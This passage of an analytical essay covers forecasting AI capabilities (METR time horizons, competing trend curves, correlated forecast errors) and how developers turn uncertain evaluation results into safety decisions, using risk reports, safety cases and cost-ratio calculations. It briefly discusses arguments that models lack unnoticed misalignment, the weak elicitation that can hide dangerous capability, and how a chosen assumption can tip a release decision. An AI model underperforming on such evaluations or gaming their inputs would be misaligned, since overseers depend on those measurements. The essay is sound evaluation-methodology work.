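One forecast has a stated interval and a nearly complete outcome. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Cotra extended the 2019–2025 trend, which gave slightly less than 20 hours, and raised the median to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. The 60% interval ran from 15 hours (the 20th percentile) to 40 hours (the 80th).

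By March 5, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 longest software tasks at least once. With ten months of the year left, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours by then, if it could be measured.

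METR published new estimates on November 20, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. At that rate, the length would grow from 40 hours on November 20 to about 52 by the end of December.

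The interval score for Cotra's forecast depends heavily on the exact outcome. For a 60% interval, the penalty is the width of the range, here 1.4 doublings, plus 5 for each doubling by which the outcome falls outside it. The penalty would be 1.4 if the outcome were 40 hours, 3.3 if it were 52, and 8.0 if it were 100.

The 40-hour figure may not be the right one to use, because METR changed its suite twice after the forecast. Two weeks after the forecast, METR (2026) enlarged the suite, and GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. The November suite has more open-ended work and far longer tasks. If the two changes together moved horizons by up to 55% in either direction, 40 hours on the new tasks would correspond to between 26 and 62 hours on the tasks Cotra was forecasting. Twenty-six hours is close to the January median, but 62 hours is far outside the range.

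Even a clear miss would be weak evidence about Cotra's calibration, since a well-calibrated 60% interval misses 40% of the time. The width of the range is more informative. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 spans 3.5 doublings. If the error is roughly normal on that scale, a 60% interval from the same data would span about 1.5 doublings. Cotra's range for a model a year away was therefore slightly narrower than the uncertainty about a model METR had already tested. Some of that uncertainty would cancel if METR measured both models on the same tasks, but much less cancels when the tasks change.

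### Curves that fit the past equally well

A forecaster who extends a trend also has to choose its shape. Moss's *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's results. In the linear one, ability rises steadily over time, so the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic curve allows growth to speed up, the power-law curve allows it to speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. Moss compared how well each curve predicts results left out of the fitting and found almost no difference between them. Their forecasts differ a great deal:

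| Curve | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never reached | Almost never reached |

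The linear and quadratic curves predict dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so none accounts for this difference. If a forecaster gives the linear and quadratic curves equal weight, the combined 95% interval for the 125-year horizon runs from roughly late 2028 to mid-2033, about twice as wide as the interval from the linear curve alone. Giving the saturating curve more than a 2.5% chance as well would leave the interval with no upper end.

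A METR researcher replied to Moss that results going back to 2019 would probably favour the linear curve or a power law that speeds up slightly. Moss added the older models and still found little difference in fit between the curves. The older data also have a visible kink, which no single smooth curve describes well.

Because of the kink, forecasters must also choose how much of the past to use. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the enlarged January suite, estimates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Starting from five hours, a year of growth gives 15 hours at the older rate and 50 at the newer one. Cotra's range therefore started at the older rate's result and ended below the newer rate's. The analysis predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of computing spending.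 The doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November is equivalent to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

Some of the historical growth in time horizons may come from measuring task difficulty by how long tasks take humans. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so growth would look too fast in the years when the best models were in that range. This doesn't explain the recent acceleration, which happened at horizons of an hour or more.

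The choice of curve and starting date hardly matters for an interval a few months ahead, because all the curves pass through the same recent results. A year or more ahead, it can matter more than the scatter around any one curve. For these longer forecasts, a forecaster should compute the interval under several curves and starting dates, and combine the distributions instead of picking the best fit.

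### Several misses from one surprise

The tournament's four AI results were not independent, because better training methods raise scores on mathematics, general knowledge and long texts together. Treating them as separate tests therefore exaggerates how badly the forecasters did. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance that all four would happen, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. If a single breakthrough would produce all four results, the chance of all four could be as high as the smallest individual probability, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

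If the outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, the design effect implies that four questions provide roughly as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones. Adding 20 more benchmarks from the same years would barely help, since the total could never exceed the equivalent of 1.25 independent questions. The virology result also adds less evidence than it appears to, because o3 came out of the same period of rapid progress that raised the tournament's scores.

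This limits what an evaluator can learn about how wide to make her intervals. Suppose she computes a widening factor from 30 benchmark forecasts that all had target dates in 2025. If AI progress was unusually fast that year, nearly all the errors will be large, and her factor will be too big for an ordinary year. If 2025 was an ordinary year, her intervals will be too narrow for a fast year and will miss the results on most benchmarks at once.

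### Whether the errors lean low

Forecasters have underestimated test scores more often than they have overestimated them. Their forecasts were too low for all four tournament results and for the virology test. The 2025 median forecasts were too low on four of five benchmarks, though two of those misses were tiny. On the four 2025 benchmarks scored in percentages, scores averaged 6.6 percentage points above the median forecast. With only four results, the 95% interval for that average runs from −13 to 26 points, and allowing for shared causes would widen it. The 2025 survey alone is therefore not enough to show that forecasters tend to underestimate scores.

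Some forecasts were too high. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes arguments for very fast progress that could have brought horizons of eight hours by August 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours 18 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the 185 days of 2024 but without the jump those arguments implied. Cotra's first guess was probably too low, and the revised guess of over 100 hours may also prove too high.

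Forecasts of effects outside tests have erred much less consistently in one direction. Parry and colleagues' forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with language models would succeed in the laboratory, and the virologists among them were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. After seeing the result, forecasters lowered their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, were more than 100 times those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. The 2025 survey underestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, compared with an actual figure of $30.4 billion.

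An evaluator who forecasts a score a year ahead therefore has some reason to move her interval upwards. For a score of 30%, she might report 25% to 60% instead of 15% to 45%. The forecasting record doesn't support the same shift for the chance that a novice completes a laboratory procedure or that an attack succeeds, because forecasters have overestimated some of those effects. It also doesn't establish how large the shift should be for test scores, because most of the evidence comes from a few years of unusually fast progress.

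### A record that could test the intervals

The quickest improvement would be for the organisers of these surveys to report how often each forecaster's 80% intervals contained the outcome in forecasts already made. They could break this down by subject and by how far ahead the forecasts were made, and give the same figures for a trend extrapolation. They should include every resolved question, because readers remember surprises such as the olympiad result more easily than forecasts that came close.

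New forecasts need outcomes whose meaning stays fixed until they resolve. When METR replaces a task suite, it could run the same models on the old and new tasks and publish a conversion between the two sets of scores, with an uncertainty interval. A forecast like Cotra's would then have a clear result. Forecasters should also see current models' results on the exact test before they answer, so that errors about the rate of progress can be distinguished from errors about what current models can do.

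Twenty independent outcomes would be enough for a useful check of a forecasting method's calibration. A rule that accepts a method when at least 14 of its twenty 80% intervals contain the outcome would accept a calibrated method 91% of the time and a method with 50% coverage only 6% of the time. But independent outcomes are hard to get. If questions that resolve in the same period have a correlation of 0.5, they provide no more information than two independent questions, however many there are. Annual forecasts would then take at least ten years to provide the equivalent of twenty independent outcomes.

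Quarterly forecasts could provide it in two and a half years if one quarter's surprises don't carry over to the next. That would show whether intervals for the next quarter are wide enough, which is useful to a developer who expects to release a model soon. But it would leave year-ahead intervals largely untested, and economists were most overconfident at that range, where the choice of curve also matters more.

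## From an interval to a safety decision

Learning whether anyone's intervals are calibrated takes years, but a developer who plans to release a model next month has to decide now whether it needs stronger safeguards. Most developers make that decision without a numerical interval, and evaluators disagree about whether developers need one.

### How developers state their conclusions

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states its main conclusions in words. It places the model at "CB-1", the level at which people with only basic technical training could get real help making a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges that the model falls short of "CB-2", the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It holds this second judgement "with some uncertainty", but the card's summary gives no probability for it.

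Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, describes how the company reaches such judgements. Specialists collect results from automated tests, trials with human participants, attempts by experts to get harmful help from the model, and outside assessments. Colleagues comment on the analysis, and then an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. For the threshold on automated research, Anthropic mainly argued that Opus 4.8's abilities fell between those of its predecessor and those of Mythos Preview, whose risks it had already analysed. Comparing models this way is much easier than measuring the distance to a threshold, but if Anthropic had underestimated Mythos Preview, it would have underestimated Opus 4.8 as well.

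The thresholds can change. Under the earlier wording, a model reached CB-2 if it could significantly help threat actors make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Under the 2026 wording, it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number. Anthropic regards this as a clarification that would not have changed its past conclusions. An interval around a test score does not cover uncertainty about whether a model with that score could replace such a specialist.

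Developers often apply a threshold by asking whether they can rule out the capability. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company applied its "ASL-3" safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require them. OpenAI used the same phrase about Astra in August 2026, a few weeks before it concluded that the model had reached Critical. Google's alert thresholds serve a similar purpose by leaving a buffer below the critical level.

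"Cannot rule out" is an upper limit without a number. A weak test rules out very little, so this standard rightly leads to more caution when the test is weak. But two executives with the same evidence can disagree about whether a 2% chance counts as ruled out, and neither has to state the threshold they used.

Staff surveys are another substitute for measurement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Models had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so the capability determination depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and because METR had found it hard in earlier research to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. Even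 if all 16 people in such a survey thought that a model was below the threshold, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar staff who disagreed would be 17%, and that limit would describe staff opinion rather than what the model could do.

### Probabilities in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect their behaviour across many situations. It gives four arguments for this claim. Two support the conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely", and two that it is "somewhat unlikely".

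The combined probability depends on how much the four arguments overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 10% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each argument alone would lower the probability from 50% to its stated level. If the four arguments are independent, multiplying the odds gives about 0.2%. If they all depend on the same evidence, the probability stays at about 10%. "Very unlikely" could describe either figure, though they differ by a factor of about 50.

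In the same report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating to reflect uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Greater uncertainty alone can justify a higher risk rating, because a decision that compares expected harms should use the average of the plausible values, and a wider range can raise that average. Suppose the developer's median estimate of a risk is 0.1%, with a 95% range that extends a factor of 10 either way. If the uncertainty is normal on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 0.2%. If new incidents widen the range to a factor of 30 either way, the average rises to about 0.45%, although the median hasn't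 changed. A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the median rose or the range widened, but could tell from a number with an interval.

### METR's judgement on redacted evidence

In November 2026, METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the change came from AI. METR had plenty of data, but its final range still depended on judgement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

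| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval doesn't account for the choice of analysis, which alone can move the estimate from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. *Overview*, a summary of Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview, gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3 for a similar calculation, depending on when the trend is assumed to bend. METR's judged range extends further in both directions than its computed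 interval, which is reasonable, but the judged range is not a 95% interval because METR did not say how often it expects the true figure to fall inside such a range.

Outsiders can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, although a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. It also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and that much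 of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how a factor of 2 had already caused difficulty in August. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement may have been correct, but it didn't tell readers that the range extended past 2.

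METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

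An interval makes it easier to see why they could disagree. If the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 describes METR's beliefs, and those beliefs are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that growth has more than doubled is about 40%. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would put the speedup from AI at about 1.7 (80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9), so the chance that AI alone has doubled the pace is lower. For a developer who acts on a 5% chance, it hardly matters whether the best estimate is 1.9 or 2.1. News reports mostly give the best estimate, though. AP (2026) summarised the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier.

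METR could make its judgement easier to check, without revealing anything confidential, by publishing forecasts for future models. According to Bot Mutiny, it gave none. If METR published an 80% interval for Anthropic's index score in six months, anyone who could see the later score could check whether it fell inside the interval. Several such forecasts would show whether METR's judgements from redacted evidence are well calibrated.

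### What standards and official guidance require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts. They want developers to report an uncertainty measure and the number of runs along with each score, and to give results from alternative test conditions. Developers should also state:

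- which results would rule the capability in or out
- what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they recorded this in advance
- what they predict about performance in the near future
- how long reviewers had to interpret the results before deployment
- any notable disagreements over what the results mean.

The second and third items would do the most to improve intervals, because they produce a record that someone can check. But the standard covers only the quality of reporting, not of the test itself. A developer could satisfy the item on uncertainty with an error bar of one standard error, which readers easily mistake for a 95% interval. For details too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. METR's assessment of Anthropic was close to this arrangement.

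The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows companies to express their risk estimates as scores, matrices or probability distributions, or in other adequate formats, including qualitative ones. It doesn't require an interval. But a company that signs the code must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for limits in the assessment, such as weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The code doesn't specify how to calculate it.

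In the United States, NIST's draft guidance recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, which mostly account for sampling error. A developer could follow both documents by reporting a computed interval and adding a separate margin based on past retests.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers running experiments with people should reverse their usual priorities and worry more about missing a dangerous model than about raising a false alarm, because a miss does more harm. They measure uplift as the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. They argue that a study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety (their example is fivefold). When a study finds no significant effect, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects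 larger than a limit set in advance.

Suppose 3 of 50 people succeed without the model and 9 of 50 succeed with it. The uplift is threefold, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.9 to 10. Since the interval includes 1, researchers would conventionally report no significant difference. But the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 8.5, so the study can't rule out a fivefold uplift.

### Confidence in a safety case

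A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that a safety case usually ends in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Whoever approves the release also needs to know how likely that claim is to be true. A probability would help them compare arguments, find the doubts that matter most, and decide when the developer has done enough safety work.

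Barrett and colleagues separate the claim from the confidence in it. A weather forecaster might claim that a day will be sunny, with 95% confidence because such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes the forecaster's method, much as coverage describes a method for making intervals. No developer has a comparable track record for safety cases, so someone has to judge how confident to be in each part of the argument.

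They applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to part of an argument that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

A developer therefore needs about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to have 95% confidence in this small part of the argument. A more cautious method adds the doubts about each component and gives nearly the same answer, since 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%. With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence falls to 70% by the first method and 65% by the second.

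These figures look more exact than they are. If the true confidence in each component is 97% instead of 99.3%, the overall confidence drops from 95% to 81%. Hardly anyone can tell 97% from 99.3% by introspection. In the geopolitical forecasting tournament, predictions made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time. An executive can't see this uncertainty in the final percentage and could easily treat it as a measurement.

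Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that numerical confidence is hard to obtain. To make the judgements reproducible, they suggest using language models instead of experts in a Delphi process, in which a panel revises its estimates over several rounds. An outsider could then repeat the process and see the reasoning. But a panel can give the same answer every time and still be badly calibrated, so its answers would also need to be scored against outcomes.

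Their better defence of numbers is that producing them improves the argument even if nobody trusts the total. The calculation shows which component contributes the most doubt and how much it helps to have independent arguments for the same claim. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is only 4%. A safety case written only in words can have the same weak component and the same overlap between arguments, but they are harder to see.

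### One decision with three estimates

In the invented cybersecurity test, the model attempted 40 tasks five times each with one prompt and averaged 30%, against a threshold of 50%. Suppose that missing a dangerous model would cost 20 times as much as adding safeguards that it doesn't need. Let p be the chance that its true success rate is above 50%. Measuring each cost against the correct decision:

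expected cost of no new safeguards = 20p

expected cost of new safeguards = 1 − p

The developer should add safeguards when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

To calculate p, she has to treat her uncertainty about the true rate as a probability distribution, here a normal one. This is a Bayesian step and assumes that she had no strong expectations before the test. The variation between tasks and runs gives a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Adding the prompt term from the variance formula raises it to 8.7. Finally, she assumes that a better-resourced team would gain 8 points, with a standard deviation of 6:

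centre = 30 + 8 = 38

standard deviation = √(8.7² + 6²) ≈ 10.6

distance to the threshold = (50 − 38)/10.6 ≈ 1.14 standard deviations

| Uncertainty included | Chance of exceeding 50% | Add safeguards? | Cost ratio at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and runs | 0.1% | No | About 1,300 |
| Tasks, runs and prompt | 1% | No | About 90 |
| All of these and better elicitation | 13% | Yes | About 7 |

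The test results are the same in every row, but the developer releases the model as it is with the first two estimates and adds safeguards with the third. With the third estimate, the expected loss from leaving safeguards out is about 2.6 times the loss from needless safeguards, while the expected loss from adding them is about 0.9 times that amount.

She could reach the same decisions from an upper limit. Because she acts on a 4.8% chance, she needs a one-sided limit at the 95.2% level. The three limits are about 41%, 45% and 56%, and only the last is above the threshold. The lower end of the interval doesn't affect this decision, but it would matter if she wanted to claim that the model definitely had the capability.

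The right confidence level depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to add needless safeguards. A 95% upper limit suits a case where missing the danger is about 19 times as bad. The upper end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% probability above it, which suits a ratio of 39. A ratio of 1,000 would require a 99.9% limit, and nobody has enough past errors to calibrate one. Evaluators can avoid choosing a level for the developer by publishing the whole distribution, or at least the chance of exceeding the threshold.

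The same calculation can set an alert threshold in advance. If the standard errors stay about the same, the chance of exceeding 50% reaches 4.8% at an observed score of about 40% when she allows only for tasks and runs, about 36% when she adds the prompt, and about 24% when she also includes elicitation. Google's buffer has the same purpose. If a developer published this kind of calculation, others could judge whether her buffer was large enough.

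### Measured and assumed inputs

The evaluator measures the 30% score and the variation between tasks and runs. She could measure the variation between prompts by testing several, but with only one she has to borrow a figure from elsewhere. The 6-point standard deviation used here is twice what the government institutes found on InterCode. Using 3 points instead lowers the final chance from 13% to about 10%, which doesn't change the decision.

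The assumed elicitation gain has the most influence on the result. Measured gains on other tests range from almost nothing to more than 60 points. If she keeps the standard deviation at 6, she should add safeguards whenever she expects an average gain of more than about 2.4 points. The shape of the distribution is also assumed. If she instead uses the invented record of 20 retests, in which half the gains were 2 points or less but one was 66, the chance of exceeding the threshold is about 20%.

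The cost ratio depends on how bad the harm would be, who would bear it, and how much the safeguards would hinder legitimate users, so no test can provide it. A developer may count its own lost sales more heavily than harm to strangers, which gives governments a good reason to set the ratio, or the acceptable probability, themselves.

False precision is most worrying here because a single guess can determine the result of a calculation that looks rigorous. A developer who wants to release the model can enter an elicitation gain of 2 points instead of 8, which lowers the chance of exceeding the threshold to 4.4%, just low enough to avoid the safeguards.

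But leaving out the number would only hide that guess. The best protection is to have someone without a stake in the release set the assumed gain before the test, and to publish the value at which the decision would change. "We would add safeguards if we expected a gain above 2.4 points" implies much less precision than "the risk is 4.4%", and a critic with evidence of larger gains can respond to it directly.

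The break-even value also helps the developer decide whether to pay for a retest. With a 13% chance of exceeding the threshold, a retest that settled the question would be worth up to about 87% of the cost of needless safeguards. If those safeguards would cost $10 million in lost business, the retest would be worth up to about $8.7 million.

Sometimes no plausible score would change the decision, so the interval makes no difference. For example, Anthropic may go into less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the model already has the safeguards that the threshold would require. This is sensible as long as the safeguards work.

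Even a model that scored 5% may need safeguards. The normal calculation with an 8-point gain puts its chance of exceeding 50% at about 0.02%, but the record of 20 retests puts it at about 5%, just enough to require safeguards. The higher figure is almost entirely due to the one 66-point gain, so the decision depends on whether the developer's own model could make a similar jump. She could investigate by testing it with the kind of tools that produced that gain.
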